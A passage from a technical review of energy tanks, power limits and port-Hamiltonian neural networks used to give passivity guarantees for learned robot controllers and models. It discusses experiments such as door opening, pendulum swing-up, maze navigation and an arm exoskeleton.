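The result requires the torque to be constant within each step and the position sensors to sit at the motors. With a flexible cable between motor and sensor, torque times measured movement no longer equals the motor's work. The rule also uses the commanded torque, so a motor that delivers 5% more torque than commanded does 5% more work than the tank records. In the researchers' door-opening task, the network outputs target joint velocities 50 times a second, and a proportional law turns them into torques. If that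 law updates the torques more often than the network outputs targets, the controller must update the tank at the faster rate to keep the tank's energy record exact.

### Opening a door and swinging up a pendulum

Task energy is the minimum initial energy a robot needs to finish a task without emptying the tank. It depends on the task, the policy and the tank's rules, since a tank that recovers braking energy needs less at the start. *Learning passive policies* treats this number as essential for setting a meaningful energy budget. If the tank starts only slightly above the task energy, an empty tank indicates that something unusual has happened.

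The door experiment adds a tank to a policy that is already trained. In a physics simulator, a seven-joint Franka Emika Panda arm had to turn a handle and open a door whose position changed from one attempt to the next. The researchers downloaded a trained policy, ran it for 100 normal attempts and set the energy budget to the most energy used in any of them. They then applied an external force field strong enough to empty a tank of that size. Without the tank, the disturbed policy kept using energy with no apparent limit, but with the tank, its energy use stopped at the budget.

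This confirms that the mechanism works as designed on a disturbance chosen to trigger it, but does not measure how often the tank would interrupt useful work. If later episodes resemble the first 100, a budget set exactly at the most energy used in any of those 100 would have about a 1% chance of stopping the next normal run. The researchers recommend a budget slightly above that maximum. A larger margin reduces false alarms but lets a misbehaving policy use more energy.

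In the pendulum experiment, a motor at the pivot had to swing a hanging rod upright and hold it there. The tank was active during training, when a policy tries untested commands. The tank complicates learning, because the algorithm assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. The tank level depends on all earlier actions and determines when the motor will cut out, but the policy does not observe it. One solution is to add the level to the policy's observations. The researchers instead ended each episode when the tank emptied, then refilled the tank for the next. This requires a non-negative reward, because with negative rewards the policy could improve its score by emptying the tank to end the episode early.

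Using different random seeds, they trained five copies with the tank and five without it. Both groups converged to almost the same average return, and the final policies held the rod equally close to upright. During training, the learner without a tank used up to almost 50 times as much energy. The learner with a tank converged more slowly because the early endings interrupted its exploration, but its final policy used less energy and moved more smoothly.

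The result suggests that an energy limit need not reduce final performance, at least on a task with one joint. But the researchers set the constrained learner's energy budget by measuring a policy they had already trained without a tank. Anyone training on a real robot from the first episode would have to get the budget elsewhere, presumably from a simulation. Each reset also refilled the tank, so the limit applied to each episode of at most ten seconds and not to the training as a whole.

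### Budgets too large to matter

Until the tank is empty, it has no effect on the robot. If a designer starts it with a million joules, the proof of passivity still holds, but the policy behaves exactly as it would without a tank. *Learning passive policies* acknowledges that such a tank "reduces to a trick to formally prove passivity".

Energy budgets in recent experiments can be large. In *Passive Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Control for Safe Convergence in Cyber–physical Systems*, Piccinelli, Meli and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to swing up a pole hinged to a motorised cart. They based the budget of 312 J on the energy use of a conventional swing-up controller. The pole weighs 80 g and is 21.5 cm long, so lifting it from hanging to upright takes only 0.17 J. Friction accounts for much of the difference, since the cart has to move back and forth against a drag of 5 N for each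 metre per second of speed. But 312 J is also enough to accelerate the cart and pole, 230 g in total, to about 52 m/s without friction. The cart cannot reach that speed on a 40 cm track with a 15 N force limit, so the track and force limit restrict the machine far more than the certificate does.

For a simulated six-joint UR5 arm, the same researchers set the initial tank state to 500. The stored energy, ½xₜ², was therefore 125,000 J, enough to lift a 20 kg mass more than 600 m. The policy finished its task without emptying the tank, but this is very little evidence of what would have happened if the policy had failed.

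The tank proof, like passivity itself, doesn't limit how fast energy leaves, so a policy may release even a modest energy budget all at once. Refilling makes this worse, because if a tank recovers energy whenever someone pushes the robot back, prolonged pushing can build up a store that the policy later releases suddenly. Califano and colleagues describe virtual overflow valves that cap the tank's level and other valves that limit the power leaving it. These additions have become common because the basic design has no other defence against a sudden release.

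A sampled controller also enforces the energy budget only approximately. It checks the tank level at the start of a step, holds the torque for the whole step, and calculates the energy used afterwards. A joint that exerts 50 N·m while turning at 2 rad/s does 2 J of work in a 20 ms step, even if the tank held only 0.01 J at the start. The passivity inequality still holds, but the tank level can fall below zero by as much as the largest possible work in one step. If the designer chose the budget to protect a person's face, for which the earlier example allowed the whole robot only about 0.03 J, exceeding it by 2 J is a serious error. At 1 kHz, the same joint could exceed the budget by 0.1 J.

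### When cutting the torque is the wrong response

Disconnecting the policy preserves passivity, but gravity still acts on the robot. If a 5 kg forearm falls half a metre after its motors stop producing torque, it gains about 25 J of kinetic energy. That energy was already in H as potential energy, so the certificate remains valid throughout the fall. A robot that is holding a patient's leg or a pan of hot oil needs a better response than zero torque.

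For the pendulum, the researchers suggest braking the joints when an episode ends on a real robot. A brake only removes energy, so the proof still holds, and the arm usually ends up in a safer position. Another option is to run gravity compensation outside the tank, as a fixed function that behaves like a counterweight and cannot produce net energy over a cycle. Either way, the designer has to check the fallback for each task, because a safe stop and a fall can both be passive.

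In a hardware trial by Piccinelli and colleagues, an energy limit conflicted with the control objective. Their controller uses the learned policy to bring the pole close to upright, then switches to a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller designed for the linearised equations near a balance point. They prove that the combination converges to upright if the learned policy always brings the state back into the LQR's region. In the trial, someone pushed the pole several times between 12 and 30 seconds. The controller recovered from the smaller pushes, but a large one at 30 seconds emptied the tank, so the force dropped to zero and the pole moved freely without returning to upright.

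The researchers count this as a success for safety because the system did not diverge, which is reasonable for a small pole on a track. But the result also shows that the convergence proof and the passivity proof cannot both apply to the controller in all circumstances, because convergence may require energy that the tank does not have. The researchers note that refilling the tank would let the policy stabilise the pole again, so whoever controls the refill decides whether the policy can do so.

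The passivity proof also covers only part of the controller. The tank records work only while the learned policy is active, so it does not count the LQR's work. Near the upright position, the machine's stability therefore depends on the LQR's own proof, which relies on a model of the cart and pole and does not extend to contact with an unknown object.

### What sampling does to a continuous-time proof

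Many controllers have no tank and are considered passive because their equations describe a passive object such as a spring. This reasoning holds in continuous time but may fail on a computer. The standard example is a virtual wall. A person pushes a motorised handle, and once the handle has moved a distance x into the wall, the motor resists with a spring force Kx. The computer reads x every T seconds and holds the force constant between readings.

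Suppose the handle moves from x_k to x_{k+1} in one step. The person does the work Kx_k(x_{k+1} − x_k) against the held force. A real spring would have gained

½K(x_{k+1}² − x_k²) = Kx_k(x_{k+1} − x_k) + ½K(x_{k+1} − x_k)².

The last term is energy that the virtual spring gains without anyone supplying it. It is positive whether the handle moves in or out, because the held force is too weak on the way in and too strong on the way out. With K = 1000 N/m, a handle moving at 0.1 m/s and a computer updating the force at 50 Hz, the term is 2 mJ per step, or 0.1 W. At 1 kHz, the power falls to 0.005 W.

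Physical friction in the handle can absorb this energy. A damper of strength b dissipates at least b(x_{k+1} − x_k)²/T while the handle covers that distance, with the minimum at constant speed. Comparing the two terms shows that the damper is strong enough if b ≥ KT/2. Colgate and Schenkel (1997), in *Passivity of a Class of Sampled-Data Systems*, derived the exact condition for a virtual wall that also has a virtual damper B:

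b ≥ KT/2 + |B|.

The table gives the physical damping needed for a wall of 1000 N/m with B = 0.

| Sampling rate | Step T | Damping b needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 1 ms | 0.5 N·s/m |
| 100 Hz | 10 ms | 5 N·s/m |
| 50 Hz | 20 ms | 10 N·s/m |

The |B| term is needed because a virtual damper can add energy to the handle's motion instead of removing it. The computer estimates velocity from the last two positions, so the estimate lags the true velocity. This delay hardly matters for slow movements, but for vibrations near half the sampling rate it reverses the force, and the virtual damper pushes the handle in the direction it is already moving. The physical damper must be strong enough to compensate at the frequency where this effect is worst.

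The condition applies to a linear wall with known stiffness. A neural network has no single stiffness, but it acts locally like a stiff spring if its force output changes steeply with position. To use the formula, its designer would need to limit that steepness over all states. Both policies in *Learning passive policies* ran at 50 Hz, where the limit would have to be one-twentieth of its value at 1 kHz for the same physical friction.

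A tank works without knowing K. It subtracts w_kᵀ(q_{k+1} − q_k), the work that the held force actually does, which includes the surplus from sampling. Without the floor at zero, the virtual wall in the example would drain a 1 J tank in about ten seconds of steady movement in and out at 0.1 m/s. With the floor, it would drain the tank sooner, because the tank would not recover the energy from pushing in. Once the tank is empty, the controller cuts the force and the surplus ends. The wall can still vibrate until then, and a large energy budget would let the vibration continue for a long time.

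### Limits on power

Recent work on learned policies has mostly added a power limit to the energy budget. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, studied a robot that must find its way out of a maze by touch alone. The policy chooses how far to move, up to 3 cm in each horizontal direction, and the stiffness of a virtual spring, between 300 and 1000 N/m. The spring then pulls the arm towards the chosen point, so the policy controls the torques only indirectly. The energy for the spring's work comes from the tank. If the power would exceed the limit, the controller multiplies the torque by the ratio of permitted to requested power.

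The passivity proof for the basic tank does not need a power limit, although Zhang and colleagues say that passivity requires one in addition to an energy budget. A power limit does restrict how fast the tank releases energy and, in a sampled controller, how far it can be overdrawn. At their limit of 0.5 W and a 1 kHz control rate, one step can overdraw the tank by at most 0.0005 J, provided the controller measures the power correctly.

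They compared policies trained with and without energy constraints. Budgets ranged from 4 to 10 J and power limits from 0.3 to 0.7 W, with ten random seeds for each setting. Policies with tighter limits generally succeeded less often in training, because breaking a limit ended the episode. After training, they tested three seeds of four policies for 100 episodes each, under the same limits as in training. The policy with no energy constraint always reached the exit. The success rate was 99.3% with an 8 J budget and 91.3% with 4 J. Adding a 0.7 W limit to the 8 J budget reduced the success rate to 62%, with a standard deviation of 40 points between seeds, so at least one seed did far worse than the others.

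Zhang and colleagues then tested all four policies under the same limits of 6 J and 0.5 W, with and without a layer that enforces them. Without the layer, the policy trained with no energy constraint did worst, because it consistently exceeded the power limit. With the layer, that policy and the two trained only with a budget succeeded in essentially every episode, and no policy broke an energy limit. The improvement is partly due to the scoring, since the unconstrained policy had already found the exit every time when energy did not count. It is more informative that this policy still found the exit with the layer on, even though it had never trained with one. Training with a 4 J budget mainly made the policy use less energy, which would matter in a longer maze.

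When the tank is empty, this design freezes the stiffness instead of cutting the torque as the basic tank does, on the reasoning that a spring of constant stiffness is passive. That holds if the spring's anchor point is fixed, but the policy keeps choosing new target points, and moving the anchor of a stretched spring can add energy. In Zhang and colleagues' control law, the torque continues after the tank is empty, but the tank no longer accounts for the energy it supplies. A complete proof would therefore also need the anchor to stop moving.

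On a real Panda arm, they ran the best policy of each kind three times with the layer, and every run stayed within the force and energy limits. They also report a failure at a turn in the maze, where the policy trained without energy constraints behaved non-passively. The 4 J policy again used the least energy, which supports the claim that the ordering seen in simulation carries over to hardware. The trials are weak evidence of reliability, because three successes in three attempts are compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate as high as 63%.

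Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, limit both energy and power through a single scaling factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the command. If p is the size of the requested power, E the tank level, Δt the length of a step and P_max the limit, then

γ ≤ min(P_max/p, E/(pΔt)).

The second term addresses the overdraft by having the controller reduce the command before any step that would use more energy than the tank holds. The estimate assumes the power stays constant during the step, so it is exact only for short steps. Braking also drains the tank at the same rate as pushing, because p is an absolute value. This is more conservative than the floored rule, and the tank empties sooner.

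Their experiments also tested whether the form of the policy matters by comparing two policies with the same energy tank. One adjusts the weights of a movement primitive, a smooth curve that describes a whole trajectory with a few numbers. The other outputs a new velocity at every step. Both trained in simulated straight corridors and then had to slide a tool through a real plastic maze, about 1 m long, with turns and changes of height.

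| Real maze, same power limit | Movement primitive | Step-by-step velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89% | 60% |
| Force and torque at the wrist, 95th percentile | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
| Time above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Progress within the time allowed | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Both columns used a tank, so the difference in success comes from the form of the policy. Huang and colleagues observe that the tank intervened often with the erratic step-by-step policy and made its motion hesitant. A tank keeps a poor policy within the energy budget but doesn't make it good at the task, and a smooth policy needs fewer interventions.

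They also conclude that the tank reliably enforced the power limit on the real robot, but they measured power above the limit 2.3% of the time even with the better policy. In a 20-second run, that would be nearly half a second. This is probably because the scaling factor uses the commanded force, while the measurement uses the force at the wrist. When a moving tool strikes a wall, the contact force also depends on the arm's momentum, so limiting motor power does not limit the power of the impact, which draws on kinetic energy the arm already has.

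### A tank on a wearable robot

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *ATP*, apply energy tanks to a powered exoskeleton for the arm. The robot is in constant contact with the wearer, whose body is the environment port. A policy trained by reinforcement learning controls the muscles of a simulated arm so that it copies the wearer's movements. The simulated joint torques become a reference for how much the exoskeleton should help. Another program smooths sudden spikes and adjusts the torque when the interaction looks abnormal. In trials, it reduced the torque during a simulated collision and increased it to steer the arm away from a kinematic singularity, a posture in which the joints lose a direction of movement.

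The exoskeleton's torque controller, which runs at 1 kHz, uses two tanks. One covers the work of following the torque reference. The other covers energy that enters through an observer, which estimates joint motion so that the controller does not need acceleration measurements. Each tank has an upper limit on its stored energy, and as a tank nears its lower limit, the controller smoothly fades out the corresponding action. Beyond what the basic tank requires, the passivity proof assumes that the error in the friction model stays below a known bound and that the control gains satisfy several inequalities involving the stiffness of the cables. The proof is in continuous time, and Chen and colleagues do not extend it to the sampled controller.

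When the first tank is empty, the exoskeleton stops assisting the wearer but continues to compensate for its own weight and friction. This fallback suits a wearable machine because a complete loss of torque would leave the wearer carrying the exoskeleton's 7.78 kg arm.

In the hardware trials, a wearer deliberately drained the tank by moving the shoulder joint. The exoskeleton stopped following the torque reference, and resumed after the wearer put energy back by moving the joint the other way. In a similar trial, the elbow joint started with an almost empty tank, and the wearer restored the assistance after about 14 seconds. In simulation, Chen and colleagues also compared the controller with and without the tanks under a periodic torque command. Without the tanks, the controller released net energy into the surroundings in every cycle.

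In these trials, the wearer has limited control over the energy budget, since they can refill the tank by doing work on the robot. Over a long session, a passive exoskeleton cannot do more net work on the wearer than its initial store allows. It can still help, because holding an arm in place takes muscular effort but no mechanical work, and the exoskeleton can absorb energy when the arm is lowered and return it when the arm rises. In tests with five people, electrically measured activity fell in the main target muscles, by up to 48% compared with moving without the exoskeleton in one multi-joint task. For heavier work, such as lifting boxes onto a shelf all day, the tank would need repeated grants of energy, as it would for a walking robot.

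## A learned model that is passive by construction

An energy tank works without a model of the machine, but engineers need models for other purposes, such as simulating a robot, planning its motions or training a policy before it runs on hardware. A neural network can learn a model from recordings by predicting how the state changes, but ordinary training does not prevent the model from creating energy. In *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, Seabourne and Cicirello (2026) trained an unconstrained network on recordings of a real double pendulum, and a few of its predicted trajectories became unstable in a way that no unpowered pendulum can. They warn that a policy trained in a simulator with this fault may learn to exploit the energy it creates.

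A model is passive by construction if the passivity inequality holds for every value of its learned weights. The port-Hamiltonian form makes this fairly easy to arrange.

### Building the inequality into a network

Three networks, or three outputs of one network, produce unconstrained numbers: a scalar N(x) and two square matrices A(x) and D(x). Fixed formulas then turn these into the parts of a port-Hamiltonian system:

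Ĥ = ln(1 + e^N), Ĵ = A − Aᵀ, R̂ = DᵀD.

The hats mark learned quantities. The first formula, called softplus, is always positive, so Ĥ has a lower bound. Transposing A − Aᵀ reverses its sign, so Ĵ is skew-symmetric. For example, if A has rows (2, 5) and (−1, 3), Ĵ has rows (0, 6) and (−6, 0). The quantity zᵀDᵀDz is the squared length of Dz, so it cannot be negative. Automatic differentiation computes ∇Ĥ, and training adjusts the weights until the predicted rate of change matches the recorded one.

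The energy balance from the port-Hamiltonian form holds throughout training, starting with the random initial weights, and at states far from any recorded data. An untrained network is therefore as passive as a trained one, so passivity is no evidence that a model is accurate.

Designers sometimes leave out the lower bound on H. In *PHAST*, Bhardwaj and Bajaj (2026) derive from J and R alone that energy never increases, and they call the system passive by construction whatever the form of H. One of their test systems is three bodies attracting each other by gravity. Its listed potential falls without limit as two bodies approach, so the model satisfies the energy balance but is only cyclo-passive, like the planet in Willems's example.

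### From conserved energy to friction

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski introduced Hamiltonian neural networks in 2019. These learn H but fix J and have no R, so they conserve energy exactly. Lagrangian neural networks do the same using positions and velocities, which are easier to measure than momenta. Real machines have friction, so later designs added a learned damping force. Bhardwaj and Bajaj note that many of these designs left the force unconstrained, so it could also add energy.

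In Seabourne and Cicirello's simulated double pendulum, friction at just 5% of its realistic level was enough to eliminate the energy-conserving network's entire advantage over an unconstrained one. At that level, the frictional torque was about 50,000 times smaller than the gravitational torque.

Their dissipative Lagrangian network learns a mass matrix M(q), a potential V(q) and a damping matrix D(q, q̇). It builds M and D from triangular factors, much like DᵀD above, so that both are positive definite, and passes V through softplus. The energy E = ½q̇ᵀMq̇ + V then satisfies

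dE/dt = q̇ᵀτ − q̇ᵀDq̇,

where τ is the applied torque. Seabourne and Cicirello prove that −Dq̇ can represent every force that vanishes at rest and always removes energy during motion, so the constraint excludes no friction law of that kind. It does exclude static friction, which holds a body still with a non-zero force, and friction that depends on past motion.

They compared this network with three others. One had the same energy terms but an unconstrained force network in place of the damping, one had no friction, and one was a plain neural network. On the pendulum, they measured how long a prediction lasted before the lower arm's angle was wrong by 180 degrees, up to five seconds. On a six-joint KUKA industrial arm, they measured R², the share of the variation in joint torque that the model explained.

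| Network | Simulated pendulum | Real pendulum | Robot torque, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissipative Lagrangian | 4.16 s | 1.75 s | 88.8% |
| Lagrangian, unconstrained force | 3.88 s | 1.64 s | 74.4% |
| Lagrangian, no friction | 1.59 s | 1.51 s | 57.5% |
| Plain network | 3.28 s | 1.48 s | 88.1% |

The simulated pendulum provided 445 training trajectories and the real one only five, each 11.7 s long. The passive model did best throughout, but on the robot it beat the plain network by only 0.7 percentage points, averaged over three training runs. The robot test also required the models only to compute torque from a given motion, not to predict over time, so a tendency to create energy could not build up. The passivity constraint did not reduce accuracy, which is a common worry about building physics into a network.

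The passivity guarantee applies to the exact formulas, and simplifying the model can easily break it. Seabourne and Cicirello replaced the learned M and V with polynomials, which made the model about three times faster and reduced R² by only 0.4 points. But fitting the entries of M separately does not ensure that the matrix stays positive definite, and a cubic polynomial for V has no lower bound unless its cubic terms vanish. The simplified model may still be passive over the arm's range of joint angles, but this would need a separate check.

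### The energy balance of the real machine

Everything proved so far concerns the model. To see what carries over, let the real machine follow the learned equations plus a model error δ:

ẋ = [Ĵ − R̂]∇Ĥ + ĝu + δ.

This assumes nothing, because δ is defined as whatever the model gets wrong at that state and input. The learned energy along the machine's real motion changes at the rate ∇Ĥᵀẋ. The Ĵ term cancels as before, which leaves

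dĤ/dt = ŷᵀu − ∇ĤᵀR̂∇Ĥ + ∇Ĥᵀδ,

where ŷ = ĝᵀ∇Ĥ is the model's port output, evaluated at the real state. The last term can have either sign, and the certificate holds for the machine only where the learned dissipation is at least as large as this term.

Suppose a model of a moving mass has the correct mass but a learned damping of 0.5 N·s/m, and its force predictions are wrong by up to 0.2 N. The momentum component of ∇Ĥ is the velocity v, so with no outside force

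dĤ/dt ≤ 0.2|v| − 0.5v².

The right-hand side is positive whenever the speed is below 0.4 m/s. It peaks at 0.2 m/s, where the error can add 0.04 W and the damping removes 0.02 W, so the learned energy can rise at up to 0.02 W. These are worst cases, in which the error always pushes in the direction of motion.

Linear damping dissipates energy in proportion to the square of the speed, but the error term is only proportional to the speed, so near rest even a small force error outweighs the damping. Friction is also hardest to model near rest. On the KUKA arm, the dissipative Lagrangian network's torque errors were most pronounced during the slow periods between movements.

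The model's energy function Ĥ can rise even when the machine creates no energy. The earlier spring, for example, was twice as stiff as its model. After release from 0.2 m, Ĥ evaluated on the real motion climbs from 1 J to about 1.43 J within 0.2 s. The machine is passive throughout, and the extra 0.43 J comes from energy that was stored in the spring but missing from the model.

Errors can also enter through the port when the controller uses an estimate ŷ of the velocity y. Bhardwaj and Bajaj tested this on a simulated pendulum with damping injection, which applies a torque −dŷ with gain d > 0. The torque removes energy at the rate d·yŷ, so it adds energy when the estimate has the wrong sign. With noise of standard deviation 0.05 rad in the position readings, the controller stabilised the pendulum in all 100 trials when it received the true velocity. It succeeded in 26 trials with a learned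 velocity estimator and in none with simple differences between readings.

### From strict passivity to boundedness

If damping b acts on a single velocity and the force error never exceeds d̄, the largest value of d̄|v| − bv² is d̄²/(4b). Integrating gives

Ĥ(t) − Ĥ(0) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ ŷᵀu ds + (d̄²/4b)·t.

For the numbers above, the last term is 0.02 W multiplied by time, or 72 J in an hour. That is a poor guarantee, but the mass loses more energy to damping as it speeds up. If the 2 kg mass is on a spring of 50 N/m, with true damping of 0.5 N·s/m and an unmodelled force of 0.2 N that always pushes in the direction of motion, the swing settles at a peak speed of about 0.51 m/s and an energy of about 0.26 J. The guarantee that energy never rises is replaced by a weaker one, that energy stays below a level set by the size of the error.

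This weaker guarantee needs a known maximum for δ everywhere the machine can go, and dissipation that eventually outgrows the error. In this example it also limits the position, but only because of the spring. Without the spring, the same force would keep the mass moving at 0.4 m/s indefinitely.

Betteti and Laurenti (2026), in *Hybrid Energy-Based Models for Physical AI*, build boundedness directly into the network. In its basic form, their model is ẋ = −x + b(x), where the architecture keeps the length of b(x) below some number r. Multiplying by x gives

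½ d|x|²/dt ≤ −|x|² + r|x|,

which is negative whenever |x| > r. Every trajectory is therefore drawn towards a ball of radius r. If a real system differs from the model by at most d̄, the same calculation gives a ball of radius r + d̄, so a bounded error enlarges the region without destroying it. The port-Hamiltonian version multiplies the right-hand side by a learned matrix with a positive definite symmetric part, which enlarges the guaranteed radius further, by roughly a factor of ten in their experiments.

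Betteti and Laurenti tested the model on two synthetic systems with two state variables each, where it reached test losses of 0.002 and 0.042. They did not compare it with other models. The matrix in both systems was symmetric, which corresponds to J = 0, so the tests did not involve the energy exchange that J describes. The model has no input port, and they leave control inputs to future work.

Computing the radius exactly would mean searching every possible output of a hidden layer with at least 128 units, so the paper takes the maximum over the training region only. It calls this estimate conservative, but the estimate may be too small, because a maximum over part of the space cannot exceed the maximum over all of it. A designer who needs to know how far the state could travel needs an estimate at least as large as the true radius.

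Outside the training data, even boundedness can fail. If the force error can reach 0.2 N plus 0.6 N for each metre per second of speed, it can exceed the force from learned damping of 0.5 N·s/m at every speed, and the balance no longer limits Ĥ. Seabourne and Cicirello correctly point out that their model remains passive outside the training distribution, so its unforced predictions settle towards rest, but nobody has measured δ there. They observed that the model overestimates dissipation where data are sparse, which they regard as a milder failure than instability. It is milder in a simulation, but a controller that relies on the machine's damping, like the motor with F = 3v in the earlier example, would be relying on damping that may not exist.

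The usual test scores do not supply the missing bound either, because R² and mean squared error measure average error over recorded states, while d̄ is the maximum over all states the machine can reach. Bounding the error between recorded states requires an assumption about how quickly the true dynamics can change. That assumption comes from the engineer's knowledge of the machine, and the network's structure cannot replace it.

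### A fitted energy function need not be physical energy

Motion data recorded with no applied force cannot determine how much energy a system stores. Without that force, a 2 kg mass with a 50 N/m spring and 4 N·s/m damper moves exactly like a 1 kg mass with a 25 N/m spring and 2 N·s/m damper if both start at the same position and velocity, but the second system holds half the energy at every moment.

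The port-Hamiltonian form allows more drastic changes. Replacing H with H + H² and dividing J and R by 1 + 2H leaves the equations of free motion unchanged, because the gradient grows by the same factor. A state with 1 joule then has an "energy" of 2, and a state with 2 joules has 6. Both versions satisfy the inequality. If g stays the same, the port output changes from v to (1 + 2H)v, so the product of output and force is no longer power.

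Measured forces can remove this ambiguity. Seabourne and Cicirello prove that if two of their models give the same torque for all positions, velocities and accelerations, they have the same mass matrix and damping force, and their potentials differ only by a constant. The proof assumes the torque is known perfectly everywhere, and they caution that a model fitted to finite, noisy data may not recover the true components.

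Bhardwaj and Bajaj measured how inaccurate the learned components can be. Their model, PHAST, receives only positions, estimates velocities from the recent history, and predicts the motion from a potential, a mass and a damping matrix. Engineers can supply some of these from known physics and leave the rest to training. The table shows results for a simulated pendulum whose damping varied with angle. The prediction error is the mean squared error in the angle over 100 steps, or five seconds. R² measures the accuracy of the learned damping, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than guessing the average.

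| Physics supplied to PHAST | Prediction error | R² of learned damping |
|---|---|---|
| Potential and mass | 0.106 | 0.996 |
| Partial, with a cap on damping | 0.092 | 0.654 |
| None | 0.298 | −96.5 |

D-LinOSS, a network of damped oscillators, was the best of six conventional sequence models, with an error of 0.435. The PHAST model without supplied physics had a lower average error, although its damping was wrong by 1.34 on average when the true values were all below 1. Bhardwaj and Bajaj explain that the damping term acts as an "error sink", absorbing mistakes in the potential and the mass. Removing the cap in the partial case showed this, as the prediction error fell from 0.071 to 0.059 while the R² of the damping fell from 0.70 to −90. Anyone choosing between the capped and uncapped models by prediction error would pick the uncapped one, whose damping is meaningless.

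On all thirteen simulated systems, which include circuits and a predator–prey model as well as mechanisms, the best PHAST version beat the best conventional model. Its error was 0.063 against the conventional model's 0.431 for a pole on a cart, and 0.320 against 0.630 for a damped double pendulum. Much of this advantage may come from the physics supplied to PHAST but not to the conventional models, so the PHAST version without that physics is the fairer comparison. Its error on the cart was still only 0.109, but its lead over D-LinOSS on the pendulum was smaller than the variation between D-LinOSS's training runs.

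A wrong split between energy and damping matters more to a safety case than the forecast does. An engineer cannot apply a limit in joules, such as the 0.03 J from the collision example, to an Ĥ whose scale the data do not determine. Inflated damping adds no real safety margin either, because an equal and opposite term in δ cancels the excess in R̂ in the balance along the true dynamics. An energy tank avoids this problem because its record does not depend on Ĥ.

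### When the solver adds energy

Simulating a passive model in steps can break its energy balance, as sampling did for the virtual wall. The simplest method, explicit Euler, multiplies the current rate of change by the step length h and adds the result to the state. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k with damping b, each step multiplies the squared amplitude of an oscillation by

1 − (b/m)h + (k/m)h².

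The second term is the damping, and the third is energy that the solver adds. With m = 2 kg, k = 50 N/m and b = 0.5 N·s/m, the two cancel at a step of 10 ms, so the simulated model oscillates forever despite its damping. At 20 ms the factor is 1.005, so the simulated energy grows by about 28% each second even though the model is passive.

PHAST uses a better solver, which applies half of the damping, then a step of frictionless motion, then the other half. The middle step uses a leapfrog method, which prevents energy errors from accumulating in an undamped oscillation if the step is short enough. Bhardwaj and Bajaj acknowledge that the energy can still rise. Each half-step of damping multiplies the momentum by 1 − hb/(2m), so if the damping coefficient b is very large, the momentum reverses direction and grows. For a 2 kg mass and a 20 ms step, that happens above 400 N·s/m. A physical damper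 of this strength would be unusual, but an uncapped network can output any value, so the cap that keeps the damping meaningful also keeps the solver from adding energy in this way.

Some implicit solvers, called discrete-gradient methods, reproduce the energy balance exactly at every step, but they are slower because they solve a nonlinear equation each time. With any other solver, the proof covers only the learned equations, and the simulated trajectories need a separate check.

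### Energy in a latent space

In the models so far, x stands for positions and momenta. Some recent work applies the same equations to a latent space, a set of internal coordinates that a network learns in order to summarise images or other data. In *PH-Dreamer*, Luan and Shi (2026) do this for a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions so that a policy can be trained on those predictions. They project part of the network's internal state onto a few coordinates and train a port-Hamiltonian system to follow them.

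The inequality applies only to this second system, which runs alongside the world model. A separate recurrent network generates the imagined experience, and Luan and Shi block the port-Hamiltonian part's training signal from changing that network. The imagined motion can therefore still gain energy that nothing supplied. Even in the second system, the input is an action command and the state has no physical units, so the supplied "power" is not in watts.

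Luan and Shi also train a separate energy model on joint positions and use it to penalise policies for abrupt or wasteful actions. On six simulated control tasks, the average return was 789, against 763 for the system they built on, and a measure of energy use fell by 7.8%. The returns are the best over several training runs, which tends to overstate every method's performance. They describe the gains in return as modest and state that their constraints are not closed-loop guarantees.

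Diffusion models generate images and other data by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Darehmiraki (2026), in *Port–Hamiltonian Diffusion Models*, defines the energy of a sample as minus the logarithm of its probability density, up to a constant, and generates samples with

ẋ = (J − R − GGᵀ)∇H,

where G describes how noise enters the original process. In this setting, dH/dt ≤ 0 means that each sample moves towards more probable values. The density also changes during generation, which adds a term ∂H/∂t, and the proof sets this term aside by freezing H at one moment.

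The inequality does not guarantee that the samples have the right distribution. In Darehmiraki's one-dimensional example, H = ½x² corresponds to a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the equation becomes ẋ = −1.5x. Every starting point between −5 and 5 ends within about 0.000002 of zero after ten time units. Energy falls at every moment, as the proof requires, but the generator produces almost the same value every time. Darehmiraki claims that the equation matches the exact reversal of the noise process when H is correct, but the proof of this claim has a sign error in the substitution, which should give J − R + GGᵀ.

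He also argues that stability does not depend on how accurately the network has learned H. This is true of the learned energy when time is held fixed, for the same reason that an untrained model is passive. If H has a minimum in the wrong place, the samples settle there.

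## A controller restricted to passive behaviour

Model error weakens a learned model's certificate on the real machine. Making the controller passive, instead of the model, avoids this problem. The designer gives the controller the port-Hamiltonian form and connects it in feedback with the plant (the machine under control). If the plant is passive at the port between them, then by the interconnection theorem the total energy H + H_c, where H_c is the controller's virtual energy, can rise only if energy enters from outside the loop. The proof relies on the plant's passivity but not on its mass, its friction or the formula for H, so a model may still be useful for training, but its errors cannot invalidate the certificate.

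Restricting the controller to passive behaviour is the strongest use of passivity with learning, because the guarantee covers the real machine and holds for any weights, including those the controller has during training. An energy tank's guarantee doesn't depend on the model either, but the tank disconnects the policy when the energy budget runs out. A passive controller never needs to be disconnected, because it can only return energy that it started with or has absorbed.

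The simplest example has three weights. A PID controller adds a proportional, an integral and a derivative term:

u = −K_P y − K_I ∫y dt − K_D ẏ.

If y is a velocity, the terms act like a damper, a spring and an extra mass. Borja and Ortega prove that the controller is passive whenever all three gains are positive, so a learning algorithm can choose any positive values for them. The same reasoning applies to the networks described below, which have hundreds or thousands of weights.

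### Conditions at the port

The theorem still relies on assumptions about the hardware, including that the controller measures velocity at the point where the motor pushes. Suppose a spring joins two masses, the motor pushes the first, and the sensor is on the second. A virtual damper then applies the force −dv₂ to the first mass, where v₂ is the velocity of the second. When the masses vibrate in opposite directions, this force points the same way as the first mass's velocity, so it adds energy to the vibration.

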